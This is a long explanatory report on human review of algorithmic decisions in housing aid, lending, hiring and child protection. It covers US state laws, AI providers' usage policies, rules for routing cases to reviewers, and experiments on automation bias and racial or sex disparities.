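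In the second example, a shop's software refuses someone a credit card. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold, and may stop there. Such a review could catch a malfunction, but it would not check whether the score or the threshold was fair. If the rent office's reviewer did the same, the tenant with 65 points would learn only that their score was below 70.

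The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, and the attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January, so these details may change.

The Act also excludes some uses of AI that can affect a decision. These include fraud prevention and tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review, although a summary can determine what the caseworker notices. It is also unclear whether the Act applies to the rent office. The Act covers public benefits, but it applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", and a city department may not be one.

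If the review is poor, the tenant can't sue under the Act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually first give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation, although he can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. The Senate's version of 6 May budgeted $46,190 for the extra work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

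The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust, so one careless review of the tenant's case is unlikely to lead to any action. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that the office's promise isn't binding, and asks for at least a year to comply.

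She could still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and the Act divides fault between the developer and the organisation using the software. But she would have to show discrimination, and the organisation no longer has to produce the impact assessment that might have contained the evidence.

### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California's rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, apply when a business uses software to "substantially replace" human decision-making. They don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

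Otherwise, the business must either let people opt out and have their case decided another way, or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An opt-out could help the tenant with irregular payslips if she suspected that the software would misjudge her. Most applicants won't know this in advance, so an appeal would help them more.

These rules don't apply to the rent office, because they cover only large businesses and those that handle or sell a lot of personal data. Their list of covered decisions includes housing but not public benefits. A tenant could therefore have a right to appeal a decision made by a large private landlord's software but not one made by the city's.

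In California, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out or appeal for a hiring or admissions tool if the tool only assesses a person's ability to perform, works for that purpose, and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A business that relied on this exception would need evidence of the tool's accuracy and its effects on different groups.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

An office that uses a commercial language model must also follow the provider's contract terms, wherever the office is. The two companies' rules differ in ways that affect how the office should route cases to human review.

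| | Anthropic's *Usage Policy* | OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, healthcare access, public benefits, legal status and adjudication | Critical infrastructure, education, housing, employment, finance and credit, insurance, law, medicine, essential government services, product safety, security and law enforcement, migration |
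| Human involvement | A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it | No automation of "high-stakes actions" without "human review", which the policy doesn't define |
| Favourable decisions | No review needed for some, including granting a public benefit in full | No exception |
| Telling the person | Required | Not required in general |

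Anthropic's policy would let the office pay recommended approvals automatically and send refusals to a caseworker. If the model recommended two months' rent for a tenant who had asked for three, a caseworker would have to check that too, because a partial award isn't "wholly favorable". This exception for wholly favorable decisions doesn't cover rental applications, loans or jobs, so a private landlord would need a person to review approvals as well as refusals.

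On a plain reading, OpenAI's policy would not allow the automatic approvals, since they also affect a person's access to essential services. The rule covers "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps" with material effects. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from November 2025 referred only to high-stakes "decisions". The broader wording suits agents better, because an agent can harm a tenant by closing her file over a missing document without formally refusing her.

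Anthropic has also widened its review requirement. It said in an earlier update that the requirement applied only to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy covers anyone who uses its models for these recommendations, including an employer that ranks candidates internally. It also prohibits using the models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, even with human review.

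Both companies can suspend customers who break the rules, but the tenant would struggle to report a violation. Anthropic's customers must tell her that they used AI, but they don't have to say which model. If the office had fine-tuned an open model from another developer, neither policy would apply. Neither company requires customers to measure differences between groups, although Anthropic's policy bans discriminatory practices.

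### Ben Green's objection

Green criticises such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues from research on reviewers that they mostly cannot. The promise of human oversight also makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and to blame front-line staff when it goes wrong. In the rent office, managers could buy a poor model, give each caseworker hundreds of files and then hold the caseworkers responsible for the refusals.

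Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and to provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system.

Green argues that human review can make things worse by helping a bad system win approval, so it isn't enough to reply that an imperfect check is better than none. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that overseers may lack time or knowledge, or trust the system too much, but note that regulators still seem to prefer having them.

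A stronger reply is that reviewers do more than check predictions for errors. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings and offers extra time. A caseworker could similarly accept a cleaner's notebook of cash payments. This doesn't require the caseworker to predict better than the model, only to have relevant information that the model lacked. Green's objection therefore seems most convincing when reviewers see only the model's summary and score, and less convincing for appeals in which the person can submit new evidence.

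Some newer rules also require a little of the evidence Green wants. Colorado's August draft would require organisations to record who reviewed a case, when, with what evidence, and the reasons for their decision. Such records can expose a reviewer who never looks at the evidence. But they wouldn't show that reviews make decisions more accurate or fairer, which Green would want an agency to establish before using the system.

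Green's alternative also faces a political problem. Colorado's requirement for impact assessments was a modest step towards that alternative, but lawmakers repealed it before anyone had to carry out an assessment. Supporters of review rights can reasonably argue that lawmakers were still willing to pass a right to review.

### Reviewing cases and comparing groups

A law that requires only reviews of individual cases can leave problems undetected that comparing groups would reveal, and vice versa. Suppose the rent office reviewed refusals only on request, as most of these laws allow, instead of automatically. The model still wrongly refuses 120 qualified tenants in group A and 60 in group B. If half of those in A but only a quarter of those in B ask for a review, and the reviewers correct every mistake they see, 60 more people in A and 15 more in B get help.

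| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified tenants | 600 | 300 |
| Approved by the model | 480 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| Approved after perfect reviews on request | 540 (90%) | 255 (85%) |

The review process has created a five-point gap even though the reviewers made no mistakes, and a reviewer who reads one file at a time would have no reason to notice it. The same gap arose earlier when caseworkers corrected more errors in A than in B, but retraining the reviewers would not help here. The office would have to make it easier for tenants in B to ask for a review, or go back to reviewing refusals automatically.

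On the other hand, the model alone would have passed a test of equal true positive rates while wrongly refusing 180 people help with their rent. A duty to compare groups also gives little protection in a small office, where chance can hide a large gap between them. A tenant there can still benefit from having someone read her payslips.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring both kinds of check. Besides human oversight, it requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Public bodies must also assess how such a system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. Neither duty requires comparing final outcomes after human review, so an office could comply with both and still miss the gap in the table.

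## Choosing which cases go to a reviewer

Laws and provider contracts require many organisations to have people review certain decisions, but most still have to choose which other cases to send to a reviewer. The choice affects fairness because mistakes that no reviewer sees usually go uncorrected. Organisations can use these six routing rules alone or together.

| Routing rule | What the office needs | Cases it sends to a reviewer | Main weakness |
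|---|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | A list of sensitive decisions | Every case of that type | Reviewers may have too little time for each file |
| Refusals only | The model's recommendation | Every recommended refusal | Nobody checks wrong approvals |
| Low confidence | An estimate of how likely the model is to be right | Cases below a cut-off | Confident mistakes get through |
| Learned deferral | Past decisions by the model and by reviewers, with the right answers | Cases in which the reviewer is likelier to be right | Few offices have the data |
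| Suspected bias | Scores with and without the signs of group membership | Cases in which the two scores differ most | Ordinary mistakes and hidden forms of bias get through |
| Random sample | A list of all cases | The same share of every kind of case | Reviewers find only a few of the mistakes |

### Sorting by type of decision or by recommendation

Routing by type of decision is the easiest rule to explain and check. The housing office could send every rent application to a caseworker and use the model alone only for simple requests, such as a change of address. But if a proper review takes 15 minutes, the 2,000 applications in the rent example would take 500 hours. An office with only 250 hours would have to halve the time for each application, and hurried caseworkers may do little more than confirm the model's recommendation.

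Reviewing only refusals cuts the work to 1,060 files, or 265 hours. This makes sense if wrongly refusing someone does far more harm than wrongly paying someone, but it leaves the 220 wrong approvals unchecked. The share of refusals that are wrong also differs by group, at about 27% in group A (120 of 440) and 10% in group B (60 of 620). A caseworker who noticed that B's refusals were usually right might start to skim them and miss some of the 60 tenants who qualify.

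### Chow's rule

An office can save more time by reviewing only the cases in which the model is likely to be wrong. C. K. Chow studied this trade-off in 1957 and 1970, in work on machines that recognise written characters. Under Chow's rule, the office reviews a case when

**chance that the model is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of a review.**

If a mistake costs $1,000 and a review costs $50, the office should review every case with more than a 5% chance of a mistake. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) expresses the same rule as a confidence level. If a review costs a fraction c of what a mistake costs, the model should decide alone only when its confidence is at least 1 − c, or 95% here.

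Suppose the housing office's scores are accurate, so a tenant with a score of 65 has a 65% chance of qualifying. The system recommends refusing her because her score is below the threshold of 70, but that refusal has a 65% chance of being wrong. With a 5% limit on the chance of error, the office would review everyone who scored between 5 and 95, which could be most applicants. If a review cost $200, the range would shrink to 20 to 80. Because a refusal may lead to an eviction, the office could also set a higher cost for wrong refusals than for wrong approvals, and would then review more of the refusals.

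The rule has two weaknesses. It assigns the same penalty to every review, as if caseworkers were equally reliable on every kind of file, and it works only as well as the model estimates its own chance of error.

### How reviewing uncertain cases can widen a gap

Suppose another model makes twice as many mistakes in group B as in group A, and the office sends the 200 lowest-confidence cases from each group to caseworkers.

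| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model's mistakes | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Cases sent to review | 200 | 200 |
| Mistakes among the reviewed cases | 80 | 60 |
| Mistakes among the other 800 cases | 20 (2.5%) | 140 (17.5%) |

B's error rate was twice A's before the review, but it is seven times A's among the cases that the model decides alone. Even if caseworkers correct every mistake they see, the final error rates will be 2% for A and 14% for B, widening the gap from 10 points to 12. Both groups are better off than without any review, but A gains more. An office that looked only at the average would see only an improvement, from a 15% error rate for all cases to 10% for unreviewed cases.

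This happens because confidence predicts mistakes less well in group B. A random 200 cases from B would have contained about 40 mistakes, so choosing the 200 least confident cases helped a little. If those least confident cases had contained only 30 mistakes, the error rate among the other 800 would have risen to 21%.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found both patterns in real data. They trained models on five sets of photos, X-rays and texts, and let each model *abstain*, or decline to answer, when its confidence was low. Average accuracy rose on all five. In one set of texts, when the models answered only the half of the questions they were most confident about, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. When a model judged hair colour in celebrity photos, abstaining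 lowered accuracy for the worst group, because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was confident.

The X-ray data show how confident mistakes can arise. The task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need a diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet.

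For a cut-off t, let R(t) be the share of a group's cases in which the model is right with confidence of at least t, and W(t) the share in which it is wrong with at least that confidence. The group's accuracy among unreviewed cases is

**R(t) / (R(t) + W(t)).**

Raising the cut-off helps a group only if it removes a larger fraction of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, raising the cut-off helps if the model was right about more than half of the group's cases before it abstained on any, and hurts if it was right about fewer than half.

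The researchers chose datasets in which models were known to rely on misleading shortcuts, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Training models to minimise the error of the worst-off group was a partial remedy. It made accuracy more similar across groups, and abstaining then helped every group. However, this training requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and many offices don't have that information.

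*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a way to choose the cut-off with a statistical guarantee that the error rate among unreviewed cases stays below a set limit. A 10% limit on the average error rate would still permit the group rates of 2.5% and 17.5% in the table, so the office would have to check the limit separately for each group.

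### How reliable is a language model's confidence?

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for one. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. The questions covered arithmetic, spatial puzzles, exact words from well-known books and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. The researchers used the Brier score, the average of

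**(stated probability − result)²,**

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that says 90% and is wrong adds 0.81, while one that says 90% and is right adds only 0.01. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at random and reporting confidence that matched the chance of being right. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was one of the newest Google models in the test. An office therefore can't assume that a cheaper model's confidence is as useful as that of a more expensive model from the same company.

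The Brier score also rewards getting more answers right, so it doesn't measure confidence alone. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares stated confidence directly with accuracy. In one set of its results, confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points too high on average. The gap varied by task and was largest when the models were really unsure, which is when an office most needs a warning.

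Routing depends most on wrong answers having lower confidence than right ones. A model that is right 30% of the time and whose confidence is always 30% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help an office choose which cases to review. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using exam questions and seven open models in English and 16 African languages, including Swahili and Amharic. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 82% of the time in English and 60% of the time in the African languages; chance would be 50% in both cases. Grimbly took confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to each answer option, rather than asking the models how confident they were.

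To keep their error rate in the African languages as low as in English, the models could have answered only 7.6% of the questions. Rescaling the confidence figures for each language didn't help, because it left the order of the cases unchanged. The gap may be partly because the questions were harder for the models in those languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was equal, the gap in ranking almost disappeared. Whatever the cause, the office must either accept more mistakes for tenants who write in Swahili or send nearly all of them to a caseworker.

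*The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) proposes a measure of how much a model's calibration differs by gender, and tests six models on sentences with gendered pronouns. An office could run a similar check on its own files by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy in each group. It would need enough cases with known answers, and the housing audit with about 70 test cases would have been far too small.

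### Learning when the reviewer is likelier to be right

A case that is hard for a model may be just as hard for a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore proposed *learning to defer*, in which a program learns from past cases when a reviewer would do better. For each case, let s be 1 if the system sends it to a reviewer and 0 if the model decides. Training minimises the sum over all cases of

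**(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (reviewer's loss + cost of a review),**

where "loss" measures how wrong a decision was. If the reviewer's loss were the same on every case, this would amount to Chow's rule.

Mozannar and Sontag worked out the best possible rule when every mistake counts equally and reviews are free. The system should send a case to the reviewer if

**P(reviewer is right, given the file) ≥ P(model is right, given the file).**

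This can reverse the choice a confidence rule would make. In the invented figures below, the confidence rule sends a case to review when the model's chance of being right is below 80%.

| Type of file | Model is right | Caseworker is right | Confidence rule | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular cash income | 70% | 60% | Review | Model decides |
| Shared tenancy | 85% | 95% | Model decides | Review |

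Madras and colleagues also added a penalty for differences between groups in the error rates of the combined decisions. If reviewers are harsher on one group, the system can then learn to send them fewer of that group's cases. They tested this with the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and with health insurance records. They simulated each reviewer with a second model that had extra information, such as whether a defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime.

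The researchers simulated an inconsistent reviewer on the COMPAS data by reversing 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. The system learned to send this reviewer fewer cases involving younger defendants and more involving older ones. The best combination of model and simulated reviewer was more accurate than either alone. Learned deferral also balanced accuracy and fairness better than a confidence rule when the simulated reviewer was strongly biased.

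Real reviewers may not make mistakes in such regular patterns. Also, if caseworkers are unreliable with cash earners, learned deferral would leave cash earners to the model. They would then lose the chance to have someone consider a notebook of payments, a loss that error rates don't measure. Training the caseworkers on these cases might be better.

*Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2018) studies which judge should get each case. It models each judge as having a risk threshold for jailing people, which may differ by racial group, and assigns cases so that harsh and lenient judges balance out. On synthetic data and real bail decisions, this was more accurate and fairer than random assignment, and could ensure fairness even when half the judges were biased. But the method assumes that all judges estimate risk equally well, and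 equal group totals don't help a defendant who is still assigned a harsh judge.

In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) trained a model together with a program that chooses one or more reviewers for each case. They tested it on offensive-language posts, using both simulated reviewers and labels they collected from crowdworkers. Their method was more accurate than the alternatives, and versions with a fairness goal reduced the gap between dialects.

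### The data that learned deferral needs

A program can't learn when caseworkers are more likely to be right unless it has their decisions on many kinds of cases, along with the right answers. The housing office has 20,000 old applications with caseworkers' decisions, but it has been treating those decisions as the right answers, which makes it look as if the caseworkers never made a mistake. Learned deferral would send every case to them, unless the cost of a review outweighed the benefit. The office needs answers from another source, such as later income checks or a panel of experienced staff.

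Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, explain why ordinary office records are rarely enough. In online fraud detection, analysts may review only about 5% of purchases, mainly those where the model's prediction is uncertain. How well they do on these purchases may not predict how well they would do on the rest. When an office uses learned deferral, it also stops collecting human decisions on the cases the model decides, so it can't retrain the system properly when applicants or reviewers change.

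Selective labels also leave many of the right answers missing. Leitão and colleagues add that a model trained to leave some cases to people may become useless on those cases, so it can't help the reviewers or replace them when they are ill.

Newer work has not closed these gaps. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that existing medical imaging benchmarks don't test fairness, deferral and clinicians' workload together. It studies how to combine all three without needing to know a patient's group when the system is in use. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) presents a method with no fairness constraint and warns that the pattern of deferred loan applications could reveal applicants' demographic details.

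The routing rule can also change how well reviewers work. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods sent roughly 10% of all X-rays to a reviewer, they sent 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. That may be sensible, since these are the hard cases, but the reviewer then sees a much higher proportion of collapsed lungs than the full set contains.

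The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People whose pictures were 90% smooth classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% for people who got an even mix. Similarly, people whose pictures were 90% non-smooth were less accurate on the non-smooth ones. The participants may have doubted themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row.

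Earlier research on tasks such as airport screening found the opposite problem: people missed rare items. The galaxy study used paid online participants who got no feedback, so its results don't show which effect would be stronger among caseworkers reading mostly correct refusals. But the study undermines the assumption in learned deferral that a reviewer's error rate stays the same whatever cases they receive.

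### Ranking cases by suspected bias

An office that is mainly worried about discrimination could review the decisions that group membership seems to have changed. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, scores each applicant twice, once as they are and once with details such as sex, race and age set to the values of the advantaged group:

**shift = original score − score with the group details replaced.**

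An applicant who scores 28 but would have scored 66 has a shift of −38. If the pass mark lies between the two scores, Barach counts the applicant as harmed. Reviewers start with the largest shifts.

On a test set of 14,653 people, reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when reviewing members of disadvantaged groups or choosing at random. Only 0.9% of decisions were harmful in this sense, so reviewers would have found about 73 of the 132 harmed people by reviewing roughly 730 files. Finding 80% of them would have required reviewing 34% of all decisions.

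Barach used two datasets, neither from real hiring. The main one was Adult, a set of American census records, in which Barach treated an income above $50,000 as passing the screening. The other was COMPAS. The audited systems were simple statistical models that Barach had trained on these records. Their inputs included the group details, so replacing those details was easy.

The 55% is also an odd measure of success, because Barach defines harm by the same rescoring that produces the ranking. The software could list every refusal that rescoring turns into a pass, and reviewers would find all the harmed candidates by reading 0.9% of the files. Discrimination that works through other details is harder to find, and the study shows how much can remain. After Barach reversed every decision that the group details had changed, the impact ratio for women in the census data rose from 0.08 to only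 0.45, partly because education and working hours also differ between groups.

The housing office could similarly rescore its live applications under different names, running each version several times to allow for noise. Like the matched-application test, this would not help a tenant whose low score came from a missing lease or irregular payslips.

### Limited reviewer time and unequal delay

The cases these rules select all need time from the same caseworkers. Leitão and colleagues point out that learned deferral would send every case to the best reviewer, who might have time for only the hardest ones. With a fixed confidence cut-off, a busy month or a change in applicants can also produce far more reviews than the staff can handle.

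A backlog makes some groups wait longer than others. Suppose the housing office's 1,060 recommended refusals arrive together and caseworkers review 100 a week in random order. Applicants in the queue wait about 5.3 weeks on average. Because 62% of applicants in B join the queue, compared with 44% in A, the average wait across all applicants is 3.3 weeks in B and 2.3 weeks in A.

In both groups, qualified tenants wait about 1.1 weeks on average, because the model wrongly refuses 20% of them in each group. The two averages could differ under a confidence rule, for instance if more of B's qualified tenants had irregular payslips and so got uncertain scores. The office should compare waits among qualified tenants as well as overall.

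*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that using confidence cut-offs to choose cases for review may break British law. Models tend to be less certain about groups with little training data, so those groups' loan applications would go to manual review more often, take longer and depend more on which loan officer handled them. Under the Equality Act, this could be indirect discrimination unless the lender showed that the rule was a proportionate way to reduce mistakes. The argument is based on legal principles and earlier research, and the paper does not measure waiting times at any lender.

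Referral rates don't have to differ between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested a system that predicts pupils' answers and abstains on about 20% of them. It abstained at similar rates for girls, boys and pupils who gave no gender (19% to 22%), but the rate rose from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones. Equal rates by age would have required a separate cut-off for each year group. In lending, separate cut-offs by race or sex could equalise waiting times, but lenders would be openly treating applicants differently because of their group.

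Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the officer every prediction and attach a warning to the uncertain ones, so that everyone goes through the same process. They accept that it is unclear whether warnings improve decisions. Their approach also assumes that a person decides every case, so it saves no time in an office that wants the model to settle the easy ones.

### Finding confident mistakes with a random sample

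In the example with the two error rates, 160 mistakes remain among the 1,600 cases that no caseworker sees, and 140 of them are in group B. Reviewing fewer cases to save money would leave more mistakes in place, and the office's records wouldn't show them. Jones and colleagues found that the worst-off groups had disproportionately many confident mistakes, so the office can't estimate the error rate among unreviewed cases from the uncertain ones.

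A random sample of the unreviewed cases can reveal whether one group has more hidden mistakes. If caseworkers check 10% of these cases, 80 from each group, they should find about 2 mistakes in A and 14 in B, which suggests totals of about 20 and 140. The difference has a z-score of about 3.2, so the office could be confident that it was not due to chance. Correcting the sampled cases would fix only a tenth of the hidden mistakes, but the office would know that it needs to improve the model for group B or send more of B's cases to review.

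Detecting smaller gaps requires much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2.5% and 5%, the office would need about 900 cases from each group, more than the 800 it has. It could combine samples from several months, as long as it had not changed the model during that time.

The sample is useful only if caseworkers decide each case before they see the model's recommendation, since they might otherwise repeat its mistakes. Learned deferral also needs these independent decisions on ordinary cases, along with the right answers, which the office would still have to establish separately.

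For a small group, the office may need to check a larger share of cases, perhaps 30% instead of 10%, and count each mistake it finds about 3.3 times instead of ten. The extra checks could make that group's members wait longer. The office can avoid this for recommended approvals by paying the tenants first and checking the sampled files afterwards.

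## What reviewers do with a biased recommendation

A caseworker who reviews a refusal usually sees the model's recommendation along with the file. When the model has unfairly marked down a tenant in group B, the review helps her only if the caseworker rejects the recommendation. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, lets the mistake stand.

Reviewers can also add their own bias through *selective override*, which means departing from recommendations more readily for one group than for another. The housing office's caseworkers did this when they reversed half of the model's wrong refusals in group A but only a quarter of those in group B.

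How much harm a biased model does depends on what reviewers would have done without it. Suppose they follow the model in a share w of cases and otherwise decide as they would have alone. Then

**final gap = w × model's gap + (1 − w) × reviewers' own gap.**

If w is 0.8 and the model's gap is 10 points, even-handed reviewers end up with a gap of 8 points. Reviewers whose own gap was 20 points end up with 12, so the same model makes their decisions more equal. These figures are approximate because they assume that reviewers follow the model equally often for both groups, which leaves out selective override.

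### Copying a biased hiring model

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each screening had five male candidates. Two were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four had equally good résumés, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. The researchers dropped any screening in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, so every screening they kept had two choices of one race and one of the other.

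Everyone first screened one set of candidates without help. They then did three more screenings, in random order, with recommendations from a simulated AI system that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched preferences that the researchers had measured in three real language models. The severe version recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Here are the results for high-status jobs:

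| Recommendations | How often the system favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without a recommendation, participants favoured neither race. When recommendations were moderately biased, participants copied the bias almost exactly (w was about 1). They followed severe bias less closely (w was about 0.8). The pattern was broadly similar for low-status jobs.

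The 90% is the share of screenings in which people picked two white candidates and one of another race, so the other group still got one interview. Counting the remaining 10% as well, a white candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and an equally qualified candidate of the other race had a 55% chance, an impact ratio of 0.58. Following every recommendation would have given a ratio of 0.5, because the third interview had to go to someone of the other race. The moderate bias gave 0.71, which is still below the four-fifths threshold.

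Thinking poorly of the system did little to protect participants from its bias. When it was severely biased against white candidates, participants who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs. Hiring experience and participants' own beliefs about race and status made no detectable difference.

But the experiment made copying unusually easy. Because four résumés were equally good, participants lost nothing by following the system and had no mistake to catch. Some were probably also reading carelessly, since participants picked the unqualified man in 15% of screenings. The researchers dropped these screenings and others affected by an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526.

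Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, found weaker copying in a similar experiment on sex bias. Their 294 participants each made 60 choices between two job candidates, with an AI assistant for the middle 20. When a pair contained a man and a woman, the assistant always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others. Participants followed it about 70% of the time when the candidates had comparable qualifications. If they would have chosen men and women equally often without the assistant, w was about 0.4.

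Afterwards, Kuhl and Bush asked whether participants had noticed anything about the assistant, and only eight mentioned a systematic bias. The question was optional, so others may have noticed the bias and not said so. But 51 people tried to work out the assistant's rule and came up with a different one, for example that it preferred certain qualifications or the candidate on the left.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

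Participants in those experiments were members of the public recruited online. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, instead recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

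First, 528 members of the public acted as the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, then received some money and could return as much of it as they liked. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Those in human resources earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums, and the bankers earned more if theirs had returned more money.

A third of the professionals decided without a model. Another third had a "generic" model that used the applicants' sex and nationality. It favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The rest had a "fair" model that used neither sex nor nationality. The researchers told both groups with a model which kind they had.

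The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, but neither influenced them much. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so w is about 0.1.

The recommendations still changed who the professionals chose. Professionals favoured women when deciding alone. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they favoured men instead. The generic model also made them less likely to choose Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

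A recommendation's small influence on reviewers matters when it always favors the same group. If a model recommended the man in every one of 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, and employers chose him 55% of the time, they would hire 550 men and 450 women, an impact ratio of 0.82.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. Their data only partly support this. People who said they preferred men, or Germans, chose more of them, but the link was about equally strong with the fair model, the generic model or no model, so the fair model neither removed the effect of these preferences nor increased it.

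### Risk scores in child protection

Field studies usually compare decisions made with and without a real tool, so researchers do not set the tool's bias in advance. Several concern American child-protection agencies, which must decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. An investigation intrudes on a family, but failing to investigate can leave a child in danger.

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams of about six social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a random half of families, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The score drew mainly on the family's past contact with the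 agency and did not use race or the new allegation.

Hospital visits for injuries fell by 29% among children whose teams could see the score. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the high-scoring ones. Their notes suggest that the score helped them focus on information it left out, such as the new allegation and which adult had custody.

The racial result is large but uncertain. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children at that level. With the score, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23. For a group that size, the margin of error on a single rate is about 20 points, and the true margin is wider because siblings share one decision. The direction of the change is therefore more believable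 than its size. When children were compared regardless of risk score, the racial gap in investigations roughly halved, but that change was not statistically significant.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps, which is reassuring but weaker than showing that the gaps stayed the same.

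Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a similar score in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares about 80,000 reports from before and after. Before the score, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap fell by 3.3 points afterwards. The county did not assign the score at random, so something else could have contributed to the drop, although the researchers found no sign that the gap was already closing.

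Most of the change came from the highest-risk reports, where the gap fell by 6 points. The county investigates most of these by default, and a supervisor must approve any exception. The overall gap grew again in later years, but the reduction among high-risk reports lasted.

The gap in investigations can shrink without decisions improving, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted missed cases, in which the county did not investigate and a child entered foster care within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children, so the gap between the groups stayed at 1.5 percentage points.

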